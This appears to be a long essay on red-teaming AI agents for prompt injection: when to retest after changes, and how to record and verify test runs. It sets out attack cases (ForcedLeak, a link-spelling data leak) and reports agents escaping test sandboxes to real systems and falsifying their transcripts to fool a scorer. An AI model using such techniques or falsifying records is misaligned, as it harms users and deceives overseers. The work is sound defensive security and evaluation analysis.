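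Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes a similar rule from 2019 for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built. Their code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Browser programmers can often comply by choosing a safer language, without removing any features. Designers of AI agents usually have to give up something that customers want, because no known kind of language model is safe against prompt injection.

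In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's version and admitted that his own trifecta covers only data theft, while an attacker might prefer to have the agent delete or alter things. He soon updated the piece to object that Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it reads untrusted input and can change things but has no access to private data, even though such an agent can still do harm.

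Meta could reply that its second property covers "sensitive systems" as well as private data. An agent that can alter anything important arguably has access to a sensitive system, and so has all three properties. This reading would answer the objection, but the rule would then depend on what counts as sensitive. For deciding when to test, it is simpler to follow Willison and test any system that takes untrusted input and can change something that matters.

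Human approval, the rule's fallback, is weaker than it sounds. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its automatic check, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of those actions. The company was comparing people with its own product, so the exact gap needs independent confirmation, but Meta also concedes that a user may blindly click through a warning. A test should therefore include users who approve requests too easily.

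Models may have improved so much that this approach is out of date. Willison would like to believe this but wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. Willison still doubts that any automatic check could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package if the package's instructions look like a normal part of running software tests.

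Even if Anthropic is right, its result is a much stronger argument against banning agents that have the trifecta than against testing them, because a company can only find out whether its own agent is as resistant as Anthropic's by attacking it.

Using either rule to decide which systems need testing carries a more practical danger, because both are advice on how to build agents. A company in a hurry could say that its agent has only two of the three properties and treat this as an exemption from testing. Meta itself says that following the Rule of Two is not a "finish line". The team still has to check that the agent lacks the third property.

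### When a release cannot be undone

The makers of online services can repair every copy at once. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the ordinary Claude chat service, which remembers facts from a user's earlier conversations. Claude's web tool could not open an address the model had made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. According to Willison, Anthropic then fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

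A developer that publishes a model's weights can release a better version, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded or make their owners switch. It also can't know what those owners will build. A model that seems harmless because it has no access to email may be given access the next day. Testing before publication should therefore cover reasonably foreseeable uses with tools attached, as well as the model on its own.

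Withdrawing a product may not undo its effects. The email company could switch off its assistant within minutes of discovering a leak, but the attacker would still have the salaries. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, suggests looking for the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else must make an independent decision. This is a good test of whether a system can change "something that matters". An agent that can pay a refund has a much more serious maximum completed effect than one that can only draft it, even if both use the same model and payment system.

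### Some hard cases

In January 2024 the delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear at them on request. A chatbot like this reads untrusted text, since anyone can type into it. If it holds no private data and can only talk, the rule doesn't require a full test, which seems right. An afternoon of attempted jailbreaks would probably have prevented the DPD incident. If the same chatbot can look up parcels, it has access to people's names and addresses, so the company should test it fully.

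A web-browsing research agent with no access to private data is a harder case. Meta gives one as an example of a design that satisfies the Rule of Two, if the browser starts without the user's logins. But the agent fills in forms on sites it doesn't control. If a malicious page can make the agent post abuse or place orders, the agent needs a full test. If it can only use forms to run searches, a short test of that restriction is enough.

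Meta's internal coding agent has access to live systems and can change them, but a filter is supposed to limit what it reads to material from trusted authors. Any exemption from testing on that basis depends on the filter working, so the team should attack the filter first, for example by trying to get an outsider's comment into the agent's input. If the comment gets through, the exemption no longer applies.

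Hobbyists constantly publish small variations on models with published weights, and fully testing each one would achieve very little. It makes more sense to compare each variation with what is already public. The EU Code similarly reduces the reporting required for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A developer who relies on such a comparison should be able to show the similarity, because some changes, such as removing safeguards, can take very little work and still make a model much more dangerous.

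### Drawing the trust boundaries

All of these questions are about a system as it stands at release. Products then change, and the company needs a way to tell whether a change has created a new opportunity for an attacker. Comparing two drawings of the system's trust boundaries is a cheap way to do it. The steps are:

1. List the parts: the model, its prompt, each tool, each store of data, the users and any outside services.
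2. For each store of data, write down who can put text into it. If a stranger can, mark it as untrusted, even if the data sits on the company's own server.
3. Draw an arrow wherever data or a command passes from one part to another, and note whose permissions it uses.
4. Mark the arrows that cross a trust boundary, such as the one from a stranger's email into the model's input.
5. Starting from each untrusted source, follow the arrows through the model to everything the system can reveal, send or change.
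6. On each path, write down what would stop an attack if the model obeyed the attacker completely.
7. After a change, draw the system again and look for paths that are new, or that have lost something that used to stop an attack.

Step 6 matters most. For this step, a mail server rule that blocks unknown recipients counts, but a prompt instruction to ignore suspicious emails does not, because it works only if the model follows it. OpenAI likewise recommends tracing the path from untrusted content to a harmful effect, then identifying the independent boundary that limits it.

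The drawing can be made before the software is finished. If the red team joins at the design stage, as Majumdar and colleagues propose, the company can remove a dangerous path by deciding not to build it.

### The assistant gains a customer database

Suppose that six months after launch, the company connects its assistant to the customer database of the user's employer. A salesperson can now ask the assistant what a client last ordered and have it correct an outdated phone number. The model and the rule about attachments haven't changed, and the only change to the prompt is a line describing the new tool.

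The employer's website has an enquiry form, and whatever visitors type into it goes into their customer record. The new drawing therefore shows two routes by which strangers can reach the assistant. It also shows one more store of private data, and an assistant that can change records as well as send messages.

| Where the attacker's text enters | What the attacker wants | Position |
|---|---|---|
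| Email | The user's files, sent out | Existed before; the team tested it with 50 scenarios |
| Email | Other messages in the mailbox, sent out | Existed before, untested |
| Email | Customer data, sent out | New |
| Customer record | The user's files, sent out | New |
| Customer record | Messages in the mailbox, sent out | New |
| Customer record | Other customers' data, sent out | New |
| Email | A changed customer record | New |
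| Customer record | A change to another customer's record | New |

The company added only one connection, but the number of paths grew from two to eight. Each new source of untrusted text adds a path to everything the assistant can already reach, and each new data store adds a path from every existing source of such text. OpenAI therefore advises testing tools together as well as individually.

An attack through a customer record is realistic. Willison describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that researchers at Noma Security reported in September 2025. The researchers put instructions into a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it collected the email addresses of other potential customers and put them into the web address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted sites, but the researchers had registered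 an expired domain that was still on its list.

The company's earlier result, 10 successes in 500 attempts, is no evidence about the six new paths. All 50 scenarios began with an email, so none of them tested text from a customer record. The scorer also checked only for leaked salary data. If an email now caused the assistant to replace a customer's bank details with the attacker's, no file would leave, the question about attachments would not appear, and the scorer would record a failed attack. The company would learn nothing about the database by rerunning the same 500 attempts, even if it got the same result.

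Even though the model is unchanged, the team can't assume that the 2% rate holds for attacks on customer records. That rate was measured for the assistant with the attachment rule in place, and the rule does nothing to protect those records. The model may also trust text from the employer's own database more than text from an unknown sender. The team needs new attacks, new planted data and a scorer that also checks whether any record has changed.

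### Which changes need which test

Most changes are smaller than adding a database, and they can be sorted into three groups by the testing they need. Some need a full test, which covers every path in the drawing with attacks written for the current system. Others need a targeted test, which covers only the paths that are new or have lost some protection. The rest need no new attacks, only the regression suite that the company runs after every change.

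| Change | Test needed |
|---|---|
| New tool | Full if it can send data out or change anything important; otherwise targeted |
| New data source | Targeted; full if it holds private data and strangers can write to it |
| Wider permissions | Targeted, trying each new action from every untrusted source |
| Removed human approval | Full |
| New model version | Full |
| Edited system prompt | Targeted if the edit concerns outside content, tools or permissions; otherwise none |
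| New user group | Full if the public gets access for the first time; none for more users of the same kind |
| Update by the model's supplier | The same as a new model version |

Removing human approval should call for a full test because the earlier results may depend on that approval. If the email company stops asking users about attachments, it can no longer rely on its 2% figure, and its best evidence is the 12% from the first round. Replacing the person with an automatic check could make the system safer, as Anthropic's study suggests, but the company would have to test the replacement to find out.

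The main weakness of comparing drawings is that it misses a new model version. The model sits in the same place with the same arrows in both drawings, but the new version may react very differently to the same email. The company must therefore ask whether each change adds a path and whether it alters how well the system resists attacks on existing paths.

The same worry applies to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model. Engineers tend to edit it casually because it is ordinary text. A new greeting is unlikely to matter, but a line telling the assistant to "act on requests in emails without bothering the user" could undo months of work. Engineers can't always predict which wording will matter, so the regression suite should run even after edits that seem trivial.

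Adding users matters when it gives new attackers access to the assistant. Going from 100 employees to 200 at the same firm changes little, but if the company offers the assistant free to the public, an attacker can open an account, take their time studying how it behaves and use what they learn to write better emails.

Updates that the company did not choose are the most awkward. The larger developer may replace the model behind the same product name, and the email company may find out only when its assistant starts behaving oddly. Where it can, the email company should rent a fixed version, get a promise of notice and test the successor before switching. Connected tools can also change. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write data, and advises keeping the new action off until its owner has reviewed it. If a supplier offers neither fixed versions nor notice, the company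 should put more of its protection outside the model, where an update cannot remove it.

OpenAI's list of changes that call for a new review consists of new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments (the computers and software on which an agent runs). The list is close to the table above, but it does not single out new model versions, which is a notable gap for a company that supplies models.

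### What official texts count as a change

Official texts contain several triggers for repeat testing. The texts apply to different organisations, but a company they don't cover can still adopt the better triggers.

Measure 7.6 of the EU Code is the most detailed rule on later changes. Developers that sign must update their Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case that the model's risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give examples: further training, access to additional tools, more computing power when the model runs, material changes in how the model is used or built into other systems, and serious incidents or near misses with the model or a similar one. Better test methods also count if they cast doubt on the old results. A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the new assessment before making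 the change available. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time".

When the developer first explains why the risks are acceptable, the measure requires it to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of them comes about, it is a ground for an update. Any company could copy this practice. The email company could have written in its first report that its conclusions assumed no access to customer records. It would then have been hard to argue, six months later, that the database was a minor addition.

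Developers can still dispute what is "material" and whether their grounds for concern are "reasonable", and they make the first judgement themselves. The measure also concerns systemic risk, so a new mailbox tool offered to millions of people might qualify. One customer's decision to connect a database almost certainly would not, and the larger developer may never hear of it.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition lets a provider avoid reassessment by describing many possible future changes in the initial assessment, so that hardly anything later counts as unplanned. The provider can also claim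 that a change does not affect compliance, but resistance to attack is one of the requirements, and without testing the provider may not know whether it has changed.

Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has a simpler rule. Developers should treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and test its security again. ETSI, a European standards body, included the rule in its technical specification TS 104 223 and then in a European standard, EN 304 223. Because the rule refers to updates to the system, it can cover a new database even when the model stays the same. But it applies only to "major" updates, and a company that thinks mainly about models could sincerely regard another connector as minor.

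The payment-card industry has dealt with this problem for much longer. Its security standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses that handle card data to run penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications (Requirement 11.4). Its examples of significant changes include changes to how card data flows or where it is stored, and changes to the boundary of the systems that handle it. Checking for these changes is very close to comparing trust-boundary drawings. If the customer database held card numbers, connecting an AI assistant to it would almost certainly count as a significant change.

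Even so, the rule on cards would not guarantee the test that the assistant needs. A conventional penetration tester might examine the network and the login page without sending the assistant any malicious emails. The rule also requires a test after the change, which a business could read as permission to release first. Measure 7.6 is better on this point, because an attacker can use a new path from the day it opens.

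None of these texts covers a silent update by a model's supplier well. The supplier may have a duty to assess its own model, but the product's maker has made no change that it could report or test in advance. A good rule for products would name such updates and count any deadline from when the maker learns of them, or reasonably could have.

### Can a company test every change?

Software companies often release changes every day, and a red team that needs two weeks for a full test cannot keep up. This is the most serious practical objection to testing after changes. A rule that requires full tests too often will produce hurried tests, or encourage engineers to describe every change as minor.

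But the rule does not require a full test for most changes. A new colour scheme, a faster search or a corrected spelling neither adds a path nor removes a protection. For frequent changes, the EU Code similarly has developers run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they define in advance, based for instance on the computing power used in training or on who has access. Poor results can lead to a deeper assessment, which can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

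The email company can do the same. Once its 500 attempts run automatically, repeating them takes some computing time and very little work. Inventing new attacks takes much more work, and the drawings show where to concentrate it. The company can also test several planned changes together if it keeps them switched off until the test is finished.

Good design further reduces the work of testing. Suppose the company's software, outside the model, blocks any message to an unfamiliar address until a person or a reliable check has approved it. A new source of untrusted text still needs testing, but much of the work is confirming that the block covers the new route. Without the block, the team has to find out how the model responds to each new kind of text, which takes many more attempts and gives a less certain answer.

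Sorting changes one at a time can miss risks that build up over several changes. In March the assistant might gain read-only access to a calendar, which calls for a targeted test. In April the company lets outsiders add notes to calendar invitations, and in May it lets the assistant accept invitations and reply to them automatically. Each change looks small compared with the last, but by May a stranger can write to the assistant through the calendar and get a reply with no one else involved. The company should therefore compare each new drawing with the one from its last full test, rather than the one from last month.

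## What must the record of a run contain?

The email assistant needs a full test before the company releases the version with the customer database. The company has widened its approval rule, so the assistant must now ask the user before it sends anything to an unfamiliar address or changes a customer record. The team writes 60 new attack scenarios that cover all eight paths in the drawing and runs each five times, and none of the 300 attempts succeeds.

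A team could report "300 attacks, no successes" even if the test mailbox had been unable to send mail or the team had thrown away the attempts that worked. Customers and auditors did not see the test, so the record must contain enough detail for them to rule out these explanations themselves.

Running the test again would not show whether the company told the truth about the first run. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate is specific to one session and may not be reproducible for an audit. They suggest running the test several times to get a rough value. An honest repeat of the 300 attempts might produce a success or two even if the company had reported the first run truthfully.

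### The record, field by field

This is a shortened version of the company's record.

| Field | Entry for the email assistant | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Assistant build 2.4.1, with the supplier's fixed model version of 15 September 2026 | Whether customers get the system that the team attacked |
| Prompt, tools and permissions | Full system prompt; mailbox, file search and customer database; may send mail and edit records, with approval for unfamiliar addresses and for edits | What the assistant could have done for an attacker |
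| Attack set | 60 scenarios, seven or eight for each path, with the full text of every attack and user request | Whether the attacks were relevant |
| Attacker's budget | Two testers, 40 hours in total; they knew the approval rule but rewrote nothing once the run began | How hard the attackers tried |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; five attempts per scenario; at most 50 steps per attempt | Whether the model ran as it does for customers |
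| Transcripts | 300 complete transcripts, with every tool call and its result | What happened in each attempt |
| Scorer | Script, version 3; searches everything sent out for planted strings and compares the database before and after | What counted as a success |
| Errors and exclusions | Four further attempts stopped when the test mail server crashed; the team repeated them and kept the partial records | Whether bad results have disappeared |
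| Environment | Copy of the product with invented data; no outside connection except to the model's supplier; a scripted user who approves every request | Whether an attack could have succeeded at all |
| Date | 1 December 2026, 09:00 to 16:30 UTC | Which attacks and software existed at the time |
| Testers | Two named employees; no outside tester | Who might have wanted a good result |
| Result | No success in 300 attempts, and none in 60 scenarios | Whether the total matches the transcripts |

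How much a result of zero proves is a statistical question. But without some of these fields, nobody could even begin to answer it.

Recording permissions matters most when the test result is good. If the test account had no right to send mail, every attempt to steal the salary file would have failed, even if the model obeyed the attacker. A reader can see this from the list of permissions but not from the score alone. The same field should list any safeguards that the testers switched off. The Decoder reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, the non-profit evaluator METR published a list of what an investigation of such an incident should establish, including the models involved, the conditions and the active safeguards.

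The record needs the full text of the attack set because the number of scenarios doesn't show how good they are. The email company's 60 scenarios, for example, could all be rewordings of one clumsy trick. Srivastava and colleagues imagine testers attacking a bank's chatbot with questions unrelated to banking. The resulting rate could mislead, and comparing it with another product's rate would be even more misleading.

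Even the full text doesn't show how much effort the testers made. Forty hours is a serious attempt for a small firm, but a criminal might spend far longer on a valuable target. The entry also shows that the testers wrote their attacks with the approval rule in mind but did not adjust them as the assistant responded.

Temperature is the sampling setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a very low temperature, the five attempts at each scenario might be nearly identical, so the team would have learned little from the last four. The step limit also matters. If the assistant needed 12 steps to find and send a file but the test stopped it after ten, the scorer would record a failed attack.

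Full transcripts let a reader score the run again. The company's script looks for exact strings, so it would miss a salary file that the assistant had rewritten in base64 before sending it. Someone with the transcripts could find that leak months later, along with near misses, such as an attempt in which the assistant wrote the message to the attacker but ran out of steps before sending it. The record also needs the scorer's version, because the company's first script didn't check for customer records.

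The easiest way to make a result look better without inventing anything is to discard attempts as errors. Suppose the team had discarded 20 attempts as "technical failures". If the mail server crashed because the assistant was sending it the whole customer database, some of those attempts were successful attacks. The company should therefore decide before the run starts what counts as an error, and keep whatever each stopped attempt produced.

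Testers can easily record the test environment incorrectly, because they tend to write down what they intended to set up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which the machines had internet access, although the prompt told the model it had none. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the access, so a record copied from the plan would have repeated the mistake. The record of the environment should come from a check, such as trying to open an outside web page from the test machine just before the run.

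Testers sometimes leave the internet connection open on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, had deliberately been given internet access and took unauthorised actions there. A reader can tell whether such access was intended only if the record describes the test environment accurately.

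The scripted user belongs in this field too. The email company made its test harsh by having the script approve every request. If the script had refused them all, the approval rule would have stopped most leaks, and the result would have been little evidence of how the model behaves.

The last two fields, the date and the testers' names, take seconds to fill in. The date lets a reader see that the test could not have included an attack technique published the following week. With the testers' names, a reader knows whom to ask and whose interests to weigh. If an outside team ran the test, the entry should also include who paid for it.

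### How testing tools store runs

Common testing tools already save much of this automatically. Inspect, an open-source framework from the British AI Security Institute, writes a log file for each run. The file holds the model's name, the settings, the versions of the software packages and, if the test's code is in a Git repository, the exact version of that code. It also holds the messages, tool calls, scores and errors for every test case.

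Inspect can apply a new scorer to an old log, so a reader who distrusts the company's scoring script can replace it without attacking the assistant again. The new scorer can check only what the log contains. A better scorer could find a disguised salary file in a stored message, but it could not examine a customer database that the team deleted after the test.

PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, stores each message in a database with its time and its position in the conversation. It keeps each attack both as the tester first wrote it and as it read after any conversion, such as base64 encoding, and links the scores to the messages. This makes it fairly easy to trace how an attack developed over many turns.

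Garak, an open-source scanner maintained by Nvidia, writes a report file with the prompt, responses and scores for each attempt. It also writes a "hit log" containing only the attempts it judged successful. A team that archived only the hit log of a run like the email company's would have an empty file, and couldn't use it to show that the test had run.

These tools cannot fill in the whole record. The testers have to enter the hours they spent and describe any approval rule in the product's own software. A tool may not detect an unannounced update to a rented model. It also cannot stop someone from deleting the log of a bad run and starting again.

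### What the rules require companies to keep

Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) must keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, including the results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also describe how the model is built into AI systems, as far as they know, and keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. The AI Office can ask for all of this.

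The Model Report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Five samples are enough to show an official what a test looked like, but they are unlikely to include rare failures. In the email company's second round, 10 of 500 attempts succeeded, so five random transcripts would have had only about a 10% chance of including even one success. The right to request more is therefore more useful than the five samples, but only if the developer has kept the other transcripts. A developer could read "detailed description" as permission to delete most of them.

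The Code's reasoning about serious incidents supports keeping test records. Developers must keep documentation of these incidents for at least five years. Samwald and colleagues explain that developers cannot wait until they learn of an incident to start gathering the relevant information, because by then it may be lost, overwritten or scattered. Information about a test may be lost in the same way if nobody recognises the test's importance at first.

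For high-risk systems, Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the provider's technical documentation to include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Names and dates are useful to an inspector, and companies often leave them out. But the annex doesn't specify what a test log must contain, so a provider could sign and date a log that has only a score for each attempt. The postponement of the high-risk rules also delays this requirement.

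New York came closest to requiring a record that outsiders could test. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, aligned the act more closely with California's approach, narrowed the group of developers it covers and reduced the penalties.

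The summaries California requires contain far too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. New York probably dropped its replication requirement when it aligned its law with California's, but the final wording needs checking before anyone relies on the requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law lets the state's Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so the department could bring back something similar. Legislators had already removed a duty to hire outside auditors from the bill.

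Illinois has joined the two states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a fair argument against prescribing particular attacks in a statute, but a weaker one against requiring complete records, because a duty to keep the transcripts and settings of whatever test a developer runs would still apply as attacks change.

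### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic had transcripts of its hacking tests but for months failed to notice what was in them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its records for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests, and it eventually reviewed 141,006 runs.

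By the second day of the search, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each, a model that was supposed to attack an invented target had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the transcripts may have been the only way anyone would have learned of the incidents.

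These were capability evaluations run without the safeguards that protect released models, but the lesson about records also applies to security evaluations. Anthropic had done the difficult part by storing detailed transcripts. It says that reading them more thoroughly or monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The July search, which used AI agents to look through the files, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

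Anthropic also changed its explanation after reading the transcripts more closely. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

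Some experiments are possible only with a detailed record of the run. Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in a stored transcript, changed the evidence in front of it and observed what it did. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might cause harm but did not behave much differently. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The experiment required both the stored transcript and access to the same model, so summaries and scores would not have been enough.

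Anthropic tested whether new automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A company that uses such a monitor should also have it check actions and network traffic, and have people read some of the transcripts it clears.

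The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. Under the EU Code, for example, a developer normally has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach from when it learns that its model was involved, so the five days never begin if it never reads its transcripts. Regulators could correct this incentive not to look by requiring developers to review transcripts within a fixed time after each risky test.

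For most products, reading the transcripts would not take long. At three minutes each, a person could read the email assistant's 300 transcripts in 15 hours. The company should decide before the run who will read them, because nobody will be very motivated to do it once the scorer reports zero successes.

The job can become much harder, as METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in shows. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

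They could not read all that, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis and checked what they could by hand. The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also noticed that the model doing the analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Some of the agents under investigation were copies of the same model. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI but used free access to its models, worth roughly $400,000, and disclosed both facts.

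The records also had gaps. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR didn't get a set meant to include every agent that had used the main message board until the third visit. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and some had been cut off early. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct those times and check its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

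METR checked how complete the collection of transcripts was by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor could do the same with the email assistant by picking messages from the mail server's own log and looking for them in the transcripts.

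METR could not query the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and restricted it after the incident. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it ruled out running experiments like Anthropic's on that model. Developers should therefore store the tested version of a model along with its records when it is safe to do so.

### Falsified and selective records

METR also found that the agents had tampered with their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, the agent made the record show one command while the machine ran another. Every case METR found was a small, obvious trial of the technique, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

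The best defence against a misleading transcript is a second record that the system under test cannot access. The email company keeps the mail server's log on a separate machine for which the assistant has no password. If the transcript shows a harmless reply but the server's log shows a message to the attacker, testers can see that the transcript is unreliable.

People also have motives to alter records, and reporting results selectively takes no technical skill. A team can run the test three times and publish the best result, or drop an awkward scenario afterwards and say it was unrealistic. Registering the plan beforehand makes both harder. The email company could send its 60 scenarios, the number of attempts, the scorer and the exclusion rules to a customer or an outside registry before 1 December. If the published record later contained 57 scenarios, anyone with the plan could see that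 three were missing and ask why.

Registration cannot prove that the plan was good, or that the team wrote it before running any attacks. A dishonest team could run the attacks in secret, remove those that worked and then register the rest. A registry can reduce this risk by having an outsider choose some of the scenarios after the system version is fixed.

A hash lets a reader check whether a file has been changed. It is a short string that a program calculates from the file, and changing even one letter gives a completely different string. The company can give the hash of its record to an outsider on the day of the test. Years later a reader can recalculate the hash, and if it matches, the record has almost certainly not changed since that day.

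The company can protect the order and number of attempts by including the hash of each attempt's record in the next one. Removing attempt 137 would then break the chain at attempt 138. The company still has to send the last hash to an outsider promptly, because otherwise it could delete the attempt and recalculate every later hash. A hash is also no evidence that the contents were true, since hashing one of the falsified transcripts from the OpenAI tests would have preserved the falsehood.

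A digital signature links the record to a person or organisation. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a holder of the secret key signed this exact file. This makes it hard for the company to disown the record later. The signature does not show that the signer was honest or had read the record, and anyone who steals the key can also sign.

Secure hardware can also prove exactly which program ran during a test. Some processors can run a program in an area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter, then issue a signed statement identifying the program. An auditor could load a secret set of attacks into that area, and a developer could load its model. Neither would see the other's secret, and both would get a result tied to that model and those attacks.

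Such an audit would not prove that the attacks were any good or that customers receive the same model. It also relies on the processor's security, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into these protected areas. It would be awkward for the email assistant, because the company would have to either move the model, the mailbox and the customer database into the protected area or leave out the connections through which the attacks arrive. A small firm would probably get more for its money by having an outsider watch the run.

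### What can stay secret?

A complete record of a security evaluation is also a collection of attacks. The email company's 60 scenarios failed against its own assistant, but some might work on a competitor's. The 20 scenarios that succeeded in the first round are more dangerous, because customers may be running an old version. Transcripts can also contain personal data, and system prompts often contain business secrets.

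The company avoided most of the personal data by filling the test system with invented people, but this isn't possible when a test goes wrong and reaches real systems. Anthropic promised in July to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the affected organisations.

A record that contains attacks or trade secrets is usually made in two versions. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The developer also publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The email company could likewise publish its settings, counts and scorer, and share the text of the attacks only with readers who have a reason to see it. If it also publishes the hash of the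 full record, those readers can check that they all received the same file.

A company could remove whatever embarrasses it from the record and call it a trade secret. METR's agreements with AI companies partly guard against this. The companies may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that they did and whether its findings depend on what they removed. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased other passages, marked them as paraphrases and stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

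METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was not a security test, but checking it poses the same problem. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know that the evidence exists and roughly what kind it is, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

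Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work". In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason deserves some weight, since a safety report should not speed up a dangerous race. But it also conveniently justifies redactions that serve the company's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot test it without seeing the evidence.

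Outside evaluators have incentives of their own. METR acknowledges that, while drafting its report on OpenAI, it was aware that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. An evaluator with a legal right of access would feel less of this pressure.

Attacks usually don't have to stay secret forever. The email company can publish an old attack once it has fixed the weakness, moved its customers to the new version, and given makers of similar products time to check theirs. Until then, it can mark each removal with the kind of material and the reason, such as "Text of attack 14, withheld until customers have updated", which is far more informative than a missing page.

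## How much can a recorded run prove?

The new version of the email assistant didn't leak anything or change a record in 300 attempted attacks. A single success would have proved that it had a weakness, with the malicious email, the assistant's actions and the mail server's log of the leak as evidence. The clean result shows only that these attacks failed against this version under the recorded conditions, and other attacks might have worked.

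Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, make the same point about AI defences in general. An experiment cannot prove that a defence is robust, so the most testers can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. How strong that failure is as evidence of robustness depends on how many attempts they made and how good the attempts were. Statistics can account for the number of attempts but is almost no help in judging their quality.

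### From zero successes to an upper limit

Suppose every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, p, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on any other. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a clean run would have to be. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject solves the equation

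(1 − p)^n = 0.05

so the upper 95% limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

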